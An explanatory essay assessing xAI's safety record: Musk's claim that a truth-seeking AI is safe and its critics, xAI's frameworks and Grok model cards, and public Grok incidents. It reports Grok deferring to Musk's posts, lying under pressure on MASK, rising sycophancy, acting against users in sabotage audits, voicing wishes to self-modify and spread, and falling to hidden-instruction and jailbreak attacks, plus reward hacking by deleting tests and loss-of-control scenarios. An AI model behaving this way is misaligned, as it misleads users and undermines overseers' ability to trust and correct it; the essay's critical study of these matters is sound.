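# Is xAI's approach to AI safety responsible?

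## xAI and Musk's argument that a truth-seeking AI is safe

xAI is an artificial intelligence company that Elon Musk launched on 12 July 2023. Its stated aim, as CMSWire reported at the launch, is to understand the true nature of the universe. It makes Grok, the name of both a family of AI models and the chatbot that runs on them. People use Grok in xAI's own apps and on X, the social network that Musk bought in 2022, when it was still Twitter. SpaceX, Musk's rocket company, acquired xAI in February 2026, and with it Grok and X, according to Berg (2026), in *Gibson Dunn, Sullivan & Cromwell Lead SpaceX, XAI Merger*. xAI took the trade name SpaceXAI on 6 July 2026, a few weeks after SpaceX became a publicly traded company, as Gizmodo (2026) noted. Later in the year Trader-Zeitung (2026), in *Zwischen Superintelligenz und Schwerelosigkeit!*, reported a plan to change the name again, to SpaceXSI.

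People who worry about models like Grok mostly worry about malicious use and loss of control. Malicious use means people using a model to cause severe harm, for example with biological weapons or cyberattacks. Loss of control means humans losing the ability to direct, modify or shut down an AI system. Developers usually explain in writing what they do about both. A safety framework is a company's published policy on which severe risks it tests for and what it will do about them. It normally sets thresholds, which are test results at which the company must either add safeguards before releasing a model or not release it. A model card (some companies say "system card") is the developer's report on how it tested a particular model and what safeguards that model has. A chatbot's behaviour also depends on its system prompt, the instructions the company gives the model before any user speaks. A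 company can rewrite a system prompt in minutes, far faster than it can change what a model has learned in training.

Critics say xAI releases strong models with weak safeguards and thin documentation. Musk's general answer is that an AI that seeks the truth above all will be safe. If he is right, gaps in xAI's tests and safeguards matter less than they seem to, at least for the risk that humans lose control of AI.

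### The argument

Musk gave the argument in a public audio talk two days after the launch. The safest AI, he said, is one that is as curious and as truthful as possible, because "to a superintelligence, humanity is much more interesting than not humanity" (Fortune (2023) printed the remark). A superintelligence is an AI far more capable than any human. Musk's illustration, in Readwise's transcript of the talk, is Mars: he is a great fan of it, and still finds it much less interesting than an Earth with people on it. Laid out in steps, the reasoning is roughly this:

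1. xAI can train a superintelligence whose main aim is to understand the universe.
2. A system with that aim will want interesting things to go on existing.
3. Humanity is more interesting than whatever would be there without it.
4. So the system will preserve humanity.

Musk had two other reasons for preferring truth-seeking to the usual approach of training a model to follow moral rules: somebody has to choose the rules, and a rule can flip into its opposite. He called this flip the Waluigi problem, after the Nintendo villain who mirrors the hero Luigi, and said it cannot happen to physics because there is no such thing as "not physics".

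In the same talk, Musk argued that it is very dangerous to train an AI to be "politically correct", which he equates with training it to say what it does not believe. He drew this lesson from the film *2001: A Space Odyssey*, in which the computer HAL 9000 kills most of its crew. On Musk's reading, HAL had orders to take the astronauts to a mysterious monolith and also to keep them from knowing about it, and worked out that it could obey both by delivering them dead.

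Musk gave the fullest recent version of the argument in a February 2026 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. He said that nobody can understand the universe without existing, so an AI with that mission will want intelligence to increase, diversify and last longer. It would also want humanity to survive, he argued, because it would be curious to see where humanity goes. Musk was blunter than in 2023 about what he expects. He thinks it foolish to assume that humans could keep control of machines with a million times their combined intelligence, and he presents his plan as a way to improve the odds, not as a guarantee.

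So Musk more or less assumes that humans will lose control of AI, and he tries to make that survivable. His argument doesn't address malicious use, because a model that gives only true answers can still tell someone how to culture a dangerous virus.

### Does curiosity lead to care?

The blogger Scott Alexander replied within days of the launch talk, in Astral Codex Ten's *Contra The xAI Alignment Plan* (2023). He argued that many scientists are curious about fruit flies, but their curiosity is rarely good for the flies. A curious superintelligence might find human suffering as interesting as human happiness, or let half of humanity flourish and keep the other half miserable as a control group. It might also get bored. Alexander notes that scientists have built colonies of happy, well-adjusted rats to see what would happen, then returned to other experiments, including ones in which the rats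 drown. A superintelligence might even decide that it could study a society more efficiently by dissecting a few thousand people and simulating the rest.

Patel raised a related objection with Musk directly, asking whether people, who may be more interesting than rocks, are also more interesting than everything a superintelligence could make from the same atoms. Musk answered that wiping out humanity would only slightly increase the number of robots, all of them alike, and would lose everything there was to learn from humanity's future. Patel pointed out that the robots need not be alike, since the system could build a million varieties. Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dwarkesh Patel's 2026 Podcast With Elon Musk*, generalises the point, arguing that a system that maximises something weighs every available option, so showing that humanity is more interesting than a barren planet proves very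 little. He adds that "nowhere" is the easiest answer to get right if the aim is to understand where humanity is going.

Musk's reply has some force, because if keeping people around takes almost no resources and the information they carry is irreplaceable, a curious system has some reason to keep them. But that reason only supports keeping a sample, on whatever terms suit the study. Musk pointed out that humans could exterminate chimpanzees but have set up protected zones for them instead. People protect chimpanzees largely because they care about them, though, and whether a curious machine would care about people is the point in dispute. Musk also told Patel that he would make sure to remind Grok that humanity is its "daddy" and that it should expand human consciousness. That is an added instruction to favour humans, which Grok wouldn't need if the argument from curiosity worked as stated.

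### Do true beliefs fix what a system wants?

Patel observed that scientists in Nazi Germany and the Soviet Union discovered a good deal of true physics, yet nobody would conclude that it was safe to hand them ever more power. Musk answered that those physicists must have been very truth-seeking to make their devices work, and that someone stuck inside a system does physics within it. He mentioned the rocket engineer Wernher von Braun, who he said only wanted to go to the moon. Musk thereby conceded most of the objection, because von Braun's accurate beliefs about rockets had no bearing on where the German army aimed them.

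An AI can also know the truth and not tell it. Developers train current models partly by reinforcement learning, which rewards a model when an automatic check finds that it has solved a problem. Models sometimes learn to cheat the check, for instance by deleting the test their code was supposed to pass. Patel asked what happens once models design rocket engines that no human can verify, and get rewarded for designs that only look right. Musk said that "reality is the best verifier", because a bad engine blows up. A bad engine would fail such a test, but testing against reality selects for systems that model the world accurately, and a system also needs an accurate model to deceive well. When Patel said that a system could obey the laws of physics and still deceive its overseers, Musk replied that people fool each other all the time.

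Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares go further in *More on Some of the Plans We Critiqued in the Book*, an online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They argue that even a superintelligence that valued truth above everything would be lethal, because happy, free human beings are not an efficient way to turn resources into truths. That conclusion depends on the system pursuing its one aim to the limit, and Musk never addresses whether it would.

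### Can training produce the intended aim?

The argument looks weakest on whether training can produce the intended goal, although this difficulty is not special to xAI. Alexander imagines an AI that its makers reward for every curious act. It uncovers lost Mayan cities in Guatemala, sends probes to the moons of Neptune, and passes every test of curiosity, but its makers still don't know what goal it has learned. The goal might be complete knowledge of the position of every atom in the solar system, which would be easiest to achieve if the solar system were empty. Or it might be complexity, and by some formal definitions random noise is more complex than people are. All of these goals produce the same behaviour in training, and the differences appear only once the system has the power to act on them.

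*Maximal Curiousity is Not Useful*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, adds that "curiosity" is no easier to specify than "goodness". People are far more curious about what Arthur told Bob about Charlie than about how many valence electrons carbon has, though the number of electrons matters much more. Human curiosity follows human values, so anyone who wants to give a machine human curiosity must first solve the original problem of specifying those values.

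Musk's main technical answer is interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model. He wants "debuggers" that trace an error or an attempted deception back to its origin in training, and he credited Anthropic, a rival company, with good work on this. Such tools would be useful, but they would help a developer with a completely different aim just as much, so they are no particular reason to favor truth-seeking.

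The worry about inversion also does little to support Musk's argument. Alexander found little evidence that inversion happens in practice. OpenAI trained ChatGPT hard not to praise Hitler, and in his tests it refused to. If aims do flip, an aim of curiosity could flip as well, since wanting to learn facts about physics has an opposite even though the facts themselves don't.

Alexander's last point is that an AI built to follow its own curiosity might not obey if the plan goes wrong and people tell it to stop. An AI that follows orders could be told to be curious, and then told to stop if it started dissecting people.

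### What survives

A more modest claim holds up fairly well against these objections. A model that reports what it computes to be true is easier to check than one that has learned to misreport, and Patel, who pressed Musk hard elsewhere, said the warning against making AI lie "totally makes sense". Yudkowsky and Soares accept that companies train their models to dodge controversial subjects, and that biased answers can result. Alexander shares Musk's unease about fixing one culture's morality in a machine, because that might permanently stop moral progress. If controlling a vastly smarter system really is impossible, safety has to depend on the system's values. Mowshowitz gives Musk credit for saying so openly, which few heads of AI companies do.

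This makes honesty one requirement for a safe model, but it gives xAI no reason to skip the others, such as refusing dangerous requests, testing before release and keeping the ability to switch a model off.

### How truth-seeking is Grok?

xAI released Grok 4 on 9 July 2025, without a model card. Within a day or so the programmer Simon Willison (2025) reported that when users asked it for an opinion on a controversial question, it would sometimes look up Musk's opinion before answering. The evidence was the text of its searches. One of them looked on X for posts from Musk's own account that mentioned Israel, Palestine, Hamas or Gaza.

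xAI confirmed the behaviour a few days later. According to the company, a user would ask "What do you think?", and the model would reason that as an AI it had no opinions, but that since xAI had made it, it should find out what xAI or Musk had said and fall in line. xAI then added to the system prompt that "responses must stem from your independent analysis", and not from the stated beliefs of Musk, xAI or earlier versions of Grok. It published the change.

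Nothing in this episode suggests that anyone at xAI told Grok to defer to Musk, and the company's explanation is plausible. The episode also doesn't show that Grok got facts wrong, since the question of which side to support may have no single true answer. Grok looked up Musk's posts only some of the time, on one kind of question. Still, looking up its owner's posts is a poor way to find out what is true about Gaza, and a model whose overriding aim was truth would presumably not have done this. xAI set out to build a truth-seeking system and got one that in some situations tried to agree with its owner. This is a small, harmless case of the problem Alexander described two years earlier. The fix was also shallow, because xAI added a line to the system prompt telling the model to behave differently, which doesn't change what the model learned in training.

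A year later, xAI published a measure of something similar. SpaceXAI's *Grok 4.5 Model Card* (2026), dated 14 July, reports an "epistemic bias" rate of 20.4%, where lower is better. The test compares the model's answers to opposite framings of the same question and counts two faults: presenting facts in a way that favours one side of a contentious issue, and giving an opinion where the model should stay neutral. xAI describes the result as "contained bias" but doesn't give the number of questions, the topics or the direction of the slant, so readers can't tell whether Grok leans towards Musk's politics, away from them, or in different directions on different questions.

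Musk promoted the same model as "maximally truth-seeking" compared to its competitors, as Axios' *Musk's SpaceXAI releases new model, Grok 4.5* reported. On epistemic bias the company prints no competitor's score, so the figure can't support that. Two of xAI's other in-house tests do offer some support:

| xAI's own test | Grok 4.5 | GPT-5.5 (OpenAI) | Opus 4.8 (Anthropic) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rate of unsupported or made-up claims in single answers (lower is better) | 0.98% | 1.14% | 3.35% |
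| Honest reports of whether it did the work it describes (higher is better) | 84% | 65% | 59% |

If these results on checkable facts hold up, Grok 4.5 is comparatively accurate, and more honest than its rivals about its own coding work. But on contested questions, which Musk complains other companies' models get wrong, xAI's own test measured a bias rate of about one in five.

### Warning about AI while building it

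In March 2023 Musk signed an open letter calling for a pause of at least six months in training AI systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model. He launched xAI less than four months later. NBC San Diego reported that at the launch he said he would still pause advanced AI if he could, but that this did not seem realistic. He also said that AI needs a referee, and that spending an extra year to make human-level AI safe would probably be worthwhile.

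In Readwise's transcript, Musk defends building AI anyway by arguing that human-level AI is going to happen, so one can "either be a spectator or a participant". He said a spectator can't do much to influence the outcome, while a participant can at least offer an alternative that is "hopefully better" than Google DeepMind, OpenAI or Microsoft. He sounded less reluctant in July 2025. Hetzner (2025) reported in *Elon Musk says even if AI ultimately proves bad for humanity* that Musk thought AI would "most likely" turn out well and wanted to be there to see it even if it didn't.

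Musk was accused of inconsistency again in August 2026, after he told staff at Cursor, a coding company that SpaceX had just bought, that AI will inevitably become impossible for humans to control and that SpaceX must therefore build it before others do. *Elon Musk Just Said Something About AI That's Literally Incomprehensible* (Landymore, 2026) relayed the remarks from the news site The Information and asked why it matters who builds it first if nobody will be able to control it.

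Musk's theory does contain an answer. If control is going to fail, everything depends on the values the first such system starts with, and it would be better if they came from someone with the right values in mind. The position is therefore coherent, but it depends on the claim that xAI can train the aim it intends, and Grok 4 is not encouraging evidence of that. Others reject the starting point. The writer Rob Bensinger, quoted by Mowshowitz, says that governments could still ban the development of superintelligence by international agreement, and that people can press them to do so.

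Musk's history also raises doubts about the reply. By his account, he helped found OpenAI as a counterweight to Google because Google's co-founder Larry Page was not taking AI safety seriously enough, but OpenAI became nearly the opposite of what he had intended. He said in 2023 that he hoped xAI would not end up even worse. One reason he gave for expecting it to do better was that xAI, unlike Google's parent company or Microsoft, was not publicly traded, so it did not face stock market pressure. That reason has not applied since SpaceX went public in June 2026. Taking part is better than watching only if xAI builds and releases its models more carefully than the companies it set out to improve on.

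## What xAI has published about risks and tests

### Grok 4 without a model card

For six weeks after Grok 4 came out in July 2025, xAI published no account of how it had tested the model. Boaz Barak, a Harvard computer scientist working on safety at OpenAI, wrote on X that xAI's handling of safety was "completely irresponsible", and he also objected to Grok's companion characters. Samuel Marks, a safety researcher at Anthropic, called the release "reckless" and a break with what other major labs do. In *Elon Musk released xAI's Grok 4 without any safety reports*, Nolan (2025) contrasted the lack of a safety report with Musk's long-standing warnings about AI.

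Barak and Marks both worked for competitors of xAI, and those competitors had their own lapses in reporting. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 and took weeks to publish a card. OpenAI released GPT-4.1 in April without a card, saying it was not a frontier model. Marks admitted that the other labs' practices had problems, but said they at least tested their models before release and wrote something up. Dan Hendrycks, a safety adviser to xAI, replied that the company had tested Grok 4 for dangerous capabilities. That may well be true, but outsiders could not check it without published results.

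xAI published the *Grok 4 Model Card* (2025) on 20 August, and its contents make the delay look worse. The card names biology as the area of highest concern. On the Virology Capabilities Test, which asks how to fix laboratory experiments that have gone wrong, Grok 4 scored 60% to 71% depending on the version, against 22.1% for expert virologists. xAI says it added filters that block requests about biological and chemical weapons. But the card describes the safeguards as they stood in August, so readers can't tell which of them were in place in July.

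### The first safety framework

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, xAI and 15 other companies promised to publish safety frameworks before the next summit, in February 2025. xAI published a draft on time, but it applied only to "future models not currently in development". Grok 4 began training in about September 2024, according to a later xAI disclosure, so the draft never covered it. xAI also promised an updated version within three months, by May, but published it on 20 August, the same day as the Grok 4 card.

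The draft contained placeholder thresholds for a range of tests, such as "X% (e.g. 15%)" on the virology test. It also proposed measuring whether a model wants power, and whether it would resist having its values changed. xAI's *Risk Management Framework* (2025), the August version, replaced all this with two limits for releasing a model:

- It must answer fewer than 1 in 20 restricted questions about biology and chemistry, on a test that xAI built with SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation.
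- It must give dishonest answers to fewer than 1 in 2 questions on MASK, a test of whether a model lies under pressure.

xAI promised to add more limits, and to let staff report breaches of the framework anonymously, with protection from retaliation. It set no limit for cyberattacks, because outside tests had found its models weaker than human professionals at realistic hacking. It also kept a clause from the draft under which the benefits of a particular release might outweigh the risks that a test had found. On emergencies the wording got weaker. In the draft, xAI "would immediately notify" law enforcement of an imminent catastrophe. In August this became "may notify", if xAI thought it warranted.

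The limit on biology and chemistry is a sensible kind of rule because it tests the safeguards that users meet. But the framework doesn't specify whether the limit applies when someone is trying to get around those safeguards, which makes a large difference. xAI's *Grok 4.1 Model Card* (November 2025) reports that the filter missed 3% of restricted biology requests when people asked directly and 20% when they added text designed to trick it. For chemistry, the figures were 0% and 12%. These are not rates of dangerous answers, since the model can still refuse a request that gets past the filter. Even so, passing on direct questions alone is fairly weak evidence that the safeguards would stop a determined attacker.

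### The honesty limit

In MASK, the tester first puts the model in a situation where lying would be useful. For instance, the model might play the publicist of a festival that cheated its customers, answering a journalist's questions about it. The tester then asks the same thing neutrally to find out what the model believes, and compares the answers. The model has lied if it holds a consistent belief and contradicts it under pressure. All of the roughly 1,000 questions give the model a reason to lie, so a score of 43% doesn't mean that a model lies in 43% of ordinary conversations.

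Grok 4 had a dishonesty rate of 43%, which was within the limit, though its system prompt told it to be honest. xAI's *Grok Code Fast 1 Model Card* (2025), dated six days after the framework, reports a rate of 71.9% for the next model, a coding model, which was over the limit. xAI released the model anyway, and the card never mentions the limit.

xAI did give reasons for not being worried. It suggested that the score was partly a side effect of safety training that taught the model to answer everything except clearly malicious requests. It also wrote that the model was for coding and that it did not expect wide use as a general assistant. And the model knew less about dangerous subjects than Grok 4. These are reasonable points about the danger, which was probably small. But in the same card xAI says that people can use the model for general chat, and gives this as its reason for running the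 tests. Honesty also matters in a coding agent, whose users often rely on its own account of what it has done.

Zach Stein-Perlman, who runs the watchdog AI Lab Watch, spotted the discrepancy. The Information's *XAI Broke Its Safety Policy With Coding Model* (2025) quoted his complaint that xAI was breaking its policy "and trying to do so quietly". The charge that xAI tried to keep this quiet seems fair. It could have invoked its clause about benefits outweighing risks, or said openly that the limit made no sense for a coding tool. Instead, readers had to compare two documents to learn that the company had broken a rule it had published that same month.

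Stein-Perlman also objects to the limit itself. He argues that MASK has little to do with loss of control, the risk xAI uses it for. A model might fail because it follows an instruction to play a publicist, which hardly suggests that it would resist human control. Another might pass and still pursue its own aims when it has tools and nobody is watching. If he is right, the breach did little harm, but xAI had no useful limit for loss of control. The February draft's tests for power-seeking and resistance to correction were rough, but they were aimed at behavior relevant to that risk.

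Grok 4.1 then narrowly passed, lying 49% of the time when it reasoned before answering and 46% when it did not. xAI wrote that training the model to be honest reduces how often it lies, but both rates are higher than Grok 4's. Sycophancy, the tendency to go along with a user's mistaken suggestion, rose from 7% to 19% and 23%, according to the same model card.

### California's law and the EU's Code

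Until the end of 2025, a company that broke its safety framework faced no penalty beyond embarrassment. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), which took effect on 1 January 2026, requires the largest developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. They must also publish a report on each new frontier model by the time they release it, and tell the state about serious incidents. Each violation can bring a fine of up to $1 million.

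Two days before the law took effect, xAI replaced its policy with the *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2025). xAI says the framework complies with the law. It adopts the law's definition of catastrophic risk, a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does over $1 billion in damage. The August version had referred to more than 100 deaths. xAI also added regular internal audits and, before a model is used extensively inside the company, a review of risks such as the model evading oversight. It kept both numerical limits. From January, another release like Grok Code Fast 1 could have led to a fine under the law.

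The European influence came through the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, a voluntary code that helps companies show they comply with the EU's AI Act. It has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. In July 2025 xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, which matters most here because it covers severe risks. It said that other parts of the Act and the Code were "profoundly detrimental to innovation", and called the copyright rules "clearly over-reach". OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the whole Code, and Meta signed none of it. Companies that refuse a chapter are still bound by the Act, and xAI does publish some of what the Act requires, including SpaceXAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for Grok 4.5* (2026), which it updated for Grok 4.6.

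The framework that xAI (2026) adopted on 30 June 2026 follows that chapter closely. It adopts the Code's four main risks. xAI already covered weapons, cyber and loss-of-control risks, and the framework adds harmful manipulation, which means using persuasive models to cause large-scale harm. xAI commits to a full risk assessment at least once a year and says it may run smaller tests at other times, such as after a serious incident or when it releases an updated model. It will release a model only if it judges the risks acceptable, with a safety margin. The rules for release no longer include the clause about benefits outweighing a test's risks. In its security plans, xAI now considers state-backed attackers and insiders, whereas the earlier versions aimed only to stop thieves without state backing.

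This process is more serious on paper than the one it replaced, but it drops both numerical limits without replacing them. xAI alone decides what counts as acceptable, so outsiders can no longer catch it breaking its own rule, as Stein-Perlman did. California's law may have contributed to the change, since a company that can be fined for missing a published number has a reason not to publish one. This is a guess about xAI's motive, and the Code's emphasis on overall judgment could also explain the change.

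The framework also no longer promises to protect staff who report breaches. The practical loss may be modest, because California's law gives some protection, mainly to employees who work on catastrophic risks. The omission is still odd, because the framework is modelled on the EU's Code, which lists not retaliating against such staff among the signs of a healthy company.

### A new way of counting lies

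Grok 4.5 came out about a week after the new framework. Its model card reports a dishonesty rate of 0.67% on MASK-Rectified, a test that uses questions derived from MASK but no longer counts an answer as a lie if the model is obviously and knowingly playing a role. SpaceXAI's *Grok 4.6 Model Card* (2026) gives 1.90% for the next model, a figure the company corrected five days after first publishing the card.

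| Model | Date of card | Test | Dishonest answers | xAI's published limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 | 20 August 2025 | MASK | 43% | under 50% |
| Grok Code Fast 1 | 26 August 2025 | MASK | 71.9% | under 50% |
| Grok 4.1 | 17 November 2025 | MASK | 46–49% | under 50% |
| Grok 4.20 | 7 April 2026 | modified MASK | 27% | under 50% |
| Grok 4.5 | 14 July 2026 | MASK-Rectified | 0.67% | none |
| Grok 4.6 | 12 August 2026 | MASK-Rectified | 1.90% | none |

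The table's 49% and roughly 1% come from different grading methods, so they are not directly comparable. There is a decent case for the new method's exemption of obvious role-play, because an actor who speaks a false line is not lying. But many MASK questions apply pressure by giving the model a role, so the score depends heavily on what the grader counts as obvious role-play. xAI has not published a score for Grok 4.1 under the new method, or for Grok 4.5 under the old one. Either would show how much of the drop comes from the model and how much from the grading. Under the new method, Grok 4.6 lied almost three times as often as Grok 4.5, although both rates are low.

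xAI also changed how it uses the result. The Grok 4.5 card treats dishonesty as "a release indicator rather than a pass/fail result", so even a bad score would not by itself have stopped the release.

### What the later cards add

The cards have become much fuller. The original Grok 4 card has a handful of safety figures, while the two from summer 2026 cover jailbreaks (attempts to talk a model out of its safeguards), weapons, child safety and self-harm, among other things. These are the main results for requests that the model should refuse:

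| Test | Grok 4.5 | Grok 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Complied with a harmful request, no attack | 1.10% | 0.93% |
| Complied under standard jailbreaks | 0.73% | 0.04% |
| Complied on StrongREJECT, a public jailbreak test | 1.5% | 3.9% |
| Refused dangerous biology requests | 97.9% | 100% |
| Refused dangerous chemistry requests | 96.7% | 100% |
| Failed on self-harm conversations | 0.50% | 0.84% |

If the figures are right, these safeguards are good, and the ones on weapons improved within a month. On HackerBench, xAI's own hacking test, Grok 4.6 complied with 6.9% of the harmful or borderline requests, against 22.8% for Anthropic's Opus 4.8 and 35.7% for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. It refused none of the harmless requests. A company's own test tends to measure what the company has worked on, so the comparison with rivals deserves some caution.

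Outside testing gives xAI some support on biology. LatchBio, a biotech software company, tested whether models refuse disguised dangerous tasks while still helping with routine research. It ranked the version of Grok 4.6 then in service above every other model it had tested, and found it much better than the versions it had tested earlier. The ranking combines the two abilities, so a high place doesn't prove that Grok refuses the most dangerous requests. Combining them does suit xAI's priorities, because SpaceXAI rates refusing routine biology work as "equally serious" a risk as helping someone with malicious aims. That rating is hard to accept for the worst cases, because a single wrong answer could help start an outbreak, while a needless refusal can, as the company points out, slow the detection of one.

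xAI's fullest system card on loss of control is an earlier one, the *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026), published in April. It reports xAI's automated audit, in which another AI system built elaborate scenarios to provoke bad behaviour. The sabotage scenarios gave Grok evidence of terrible wrongdoing, such as somebody deliberately flooding a village. Grok 4.20 acted against its user's interests in 14% of them, down from 22% for Grok 4.1, and against xAI's in 4%, down from 12%. When testers asked what it would do if it had no duties or constraints, it expressed desires to modify itself, increase its own intelligence and spread. One shouldn't read too much into such answers, but xAI deserves credit for publishing them.

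The April card also reports worse results on misuse. When acting as an agent, able to use tools and take actions by itself, Grok 4.20 complied with 30% of openly malicious tasks, compared with 14% and 4% for the two versions of Grok 4.1. Attackers who hid instructions in the material it was working on succeeded 33% of the time, up from at most 5%. xAI nonetheless concluded that the model, with its safeguards, posed no significantly greater risk than earlier models.

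The Grok 4.5 and 4.6 cards include neither of those two tests, nor the sabotage audit. Their remaining material on loss of control is mostly about honesty and sycophancy. Meanwhile, the models have become more useful for building AI. xAI had an early version of Grok 4.6 try to speed up the company's chat service. In five hours, the model worked through 297 possible improvements and submitted seven, three of which went into use. The gains were small, between 1.5% and 3.1%, but it is important to know how a model behaves as an agent when it helps to rewrite the systems it runs on. The Grok 4.6 card presents this work as an achievement, not as a risk. xAI writes that the card's "primary purpose" is to set out what the model can do, and roughly three quarters of the card does that.

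Some of the figures have also been wrong. In the Grok 4.1 card, xAI disclosed that earlier refusal results, which it had described as covering six languages, covered only English. When tested in all six, Grok 4.1 answered 5% to 7% of the harmful requests, whereas xAI had reported almost none in the Grok 4 card. A revised Grok 4.5 card from SpaceXAI gives scores of 40.7% and 38.4% on a search test, the same scores as on an unrelated test a page earlier. The original card gave 84.8% and 85.3% for the search test. The company has corrected several of its errors openly, and the Grok 4.6 card includes a list of changes. But outsiders found none of these safety mistakes, and they mostly couldn't have, because many of the tests are private.

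### Late cards and missing thresholds

After Grok 4, xAI published its model cards more promptly, though not always on release day. It published the Grok 4.1 and Grok 4.6 cards on the day each model was released. SpaceXAI's *Introducing Grok 4.6* (2026) announced the latter on 12 August. Between those releases, Axios reported the launch of Grok 4.5 on 8 July, but the model's card is dated 14 July. That six-day delay was much shorter than the six weeks for Grok 4, but by then California required a report no later than release. Unless xAI had published the required information elsewhere, it was late under the law as well as by industry custom.

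The missing thresholds are a bigger problem. In the Grok 4.6 card, xAI writes that the model scores "below the FAIF safety thresholds" on dangerous knowledge. FAIF is xAI's abbreviation for its safety framework. The card cites the framework's June 2026 version for the definition of these thresholds, but that version mentions thresholds and "risk tiers" without defining either.

There may be an innocent explanation. The EU's Code asks companies to define measurable risk tiers but lets them keep some details from the public, so European regulators may have a fuller version. The public can only compare the results with the example thresholds in the February 2025 draft. Grok 4.6 scored 67.4% on the virology test, where the draft's threshold was 15%, and 90.0% on a multiple-choice test of hazardous biology, where it was 65%. These scores don't show that the model is unsafe, because the draft's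 thresholds were only examples and xAI ran the tests with the safeguards switched off. But xAI's current thresholds, whatever they are, must be far above the only ones it has publicly suggested for these tests.

xAI released Grok 4.7 on 21 September 2026. SpaceXAI's *Introducing Grok 4.7* (2026) promises the company's "best-calibrated safeguards to date", and Deutscher (2026), in *SpaceX launches Grok 4.7 with long-horizon processing, safety upgrades*, relayed its claim of record results on HackerBench and on LatchBio's test. Grok 4.7 is built on a new and larger base model, so the results for Grok 4.6 are a poor guide to it. Its successor, Grok 4.8, was still in training on 10 November, according to EconoTimes' *Musk Says Grok 4.8 Enters Reinforcement Learning Before Limited Rollout* (2026).

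## What Grok has done in public use, and how xAI responded

Grok answers people in public on X, where anyone can see its replies go wrong. If a rival's chatbot praises Hitler in a private chat, the news may never get out, so a count of scandals can't establish that Grok fails more often than other models. Grok's offensive posts are useful evidence of how carefully xAI checks its changes and how fast it fixes the ones that go wrong, but poor evidence of how it would handle a model that could help someone build a weapon.

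### "White genocide", May 2025

On 14 May 2025, Grok started bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa in replies to people who had asked about something else. The phrase refers to a conspiracy theory about an organised campaign to kill white South Africans. xAI said that somebody had changed the system prompt for Grok's account on X without authorisation. According to its statement, quoted by IT-Online, the change "directed Grok to provide a specific response on a political topic" and violated company policy.

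xAI promised to publish Grok's system prompts on GitHub, a site for sharing code, and to take comments from the public on every change. It also promised new checks to stop employees changing a prompt without review. Whoever made this change had got round the existing review, according to Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'*. Finally, xAI said it would have a team watching around the clock for bad answers that its automated systems missed.

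Publishing the prompts was a real improvement because it let outsiders see at least some of xAI's instructions to Grok. But xAI did not disclose who had made the change or how, as *xAI blames unnamed unauthorized employee for chatbot introducing white genocide into conversations* pointed out. Grok wrote that its prompt had told it to accept the story as real, but chatbots do not reliably report their own instructions.

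xAI's explanation is believable. It was also the second of its kind in about three months. In February, Grok had briefly censored sources that accused Musk and Donald Trump of spreading misinformation, and xAI blamed an unauthorised change for that too. If both explanations are true, xAI had weak control over a setting that shapes what Grok tells millions of people.

Around the same time, Grok said it was sceptical that the Nazis had killed six million Jews. The Decoder's *xAI reverses Grok's prompt changes after racist responses* (2025) reported that xAI had not clarified whether the change of 14 May had also caused this.

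### "MechaHitler", July 2025

On 4 July 2025, Musk announced that xAI had improved Grok significantly. That weekend, xAI added a line to Grok's published system prompt telling it not to "shy away from making claims which are politically incorrect", according to *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?* (Czopek, 2025). On 8 July, Grok praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler", after a robot Hitler in an old video game. xAI took the chatbot offline that day and deleted many of the posts. It released Grok 4 the next day, before explaining what had happened.

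The explanation came late on 11 July, with an apology for what xAI called "horrific behavior", as Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* reported. An update at about 11 p.m. Pacific time on 7 July had accidentally brought a set of discarded instructions back into use, according to the statement in The Post Millennial's *Grok apologizes for update that spawned antisemitic racist posts*. xAI then ran experiments to find out which instructions had done the damage. Willison (2025) reproduced its answer, which blamed three of them. They told Grok:

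- to "tell it like it is" and not be afraid of offending "people who are politically correct"
- to pick up the tone, context and language of a post and reflect them in its reply
- to reply "just like a human", keep things engaging and not repeat what the post already contained

If someone tagged Grok in an antisemitic post, its instructions to match the tone, be entertaining and not worry about giving offence could together lead it to reply in kind. xAI said the update had made Grok "susceptible to existing X user posts", including extremist ones.

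How far this was an accident is still disputed. The old instructions may well have come back by mistake. But xAI had chosen to add the line about politically incorrect claims only days earlier, and that line resembles the first of the three. xAI did not blame it, and the company's experiments may have ruled it out. Even so, xAI was deliberately pushing Grok to be less politically correct, in keeping with Musk's view that political correctness makes an AI dangerous. Czopek also thinks that Grok's training and the material it draws on probably played a part.

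The promises xAI made in May helped less than they should have. Publishing the prompt let outsiders see the new line, but it probably could not have warned them about discarded instructions that xAI did not know were active. The promised review was meant to stop employees from changing the prompt on their own. This change came through an ordinary software update, but it altered Grok's instructions just as editing the prompt would have. Either the review did not cover such updates or the reviewers missed the problem. xAI had also promised a monitoring team, and says it noticed the bad replies on the morning of 8 July, some hours after the update.

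A simple precaution that xAI had not promised might have worked better. xAI would probably have seen the problem if it had tested the updated bot on a few hundred hostile posts before releasing it on X.

In a letter of 21 July, a bipartisan group of 14 senators and two members of the House wrote that Grok had repeated a neo-Nazi trope more than 100 times in an hour (U.S. Senate, 2025). They asked Musk what tests xAI runs before an update, whether those tests screen for antisemitism, what checks it had introduced after May, and whether there had been warning signs before the July release. They treated the Holocaust remark in May as another case that xAI had blamed on an unauthorised change, which The Decoder could not establish at the time.

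Six days after the posts, the Defense Department announced a contract with xAI worth up to $200 million, alongside similar ones for Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. Senator Elizabeth Warren objected to xAI's contract in September 2025, partly because of Grok's record of false and offensive answers.

### Companions and "spicy" mode

The failures in May and July embarrassed xAI, which said it had intended neither, but its sexual and romantic features were products it meant to sell. In July 2025 it added companions to the Grok app, animated characters that users can talk to. The best known, Ani, is a flirtatious young woman in the style of anime. Barak, the OpenAI researcher who criticised the release of Grok 4, argued that companions amplify the existing problem of emotional dependence on chatbots.

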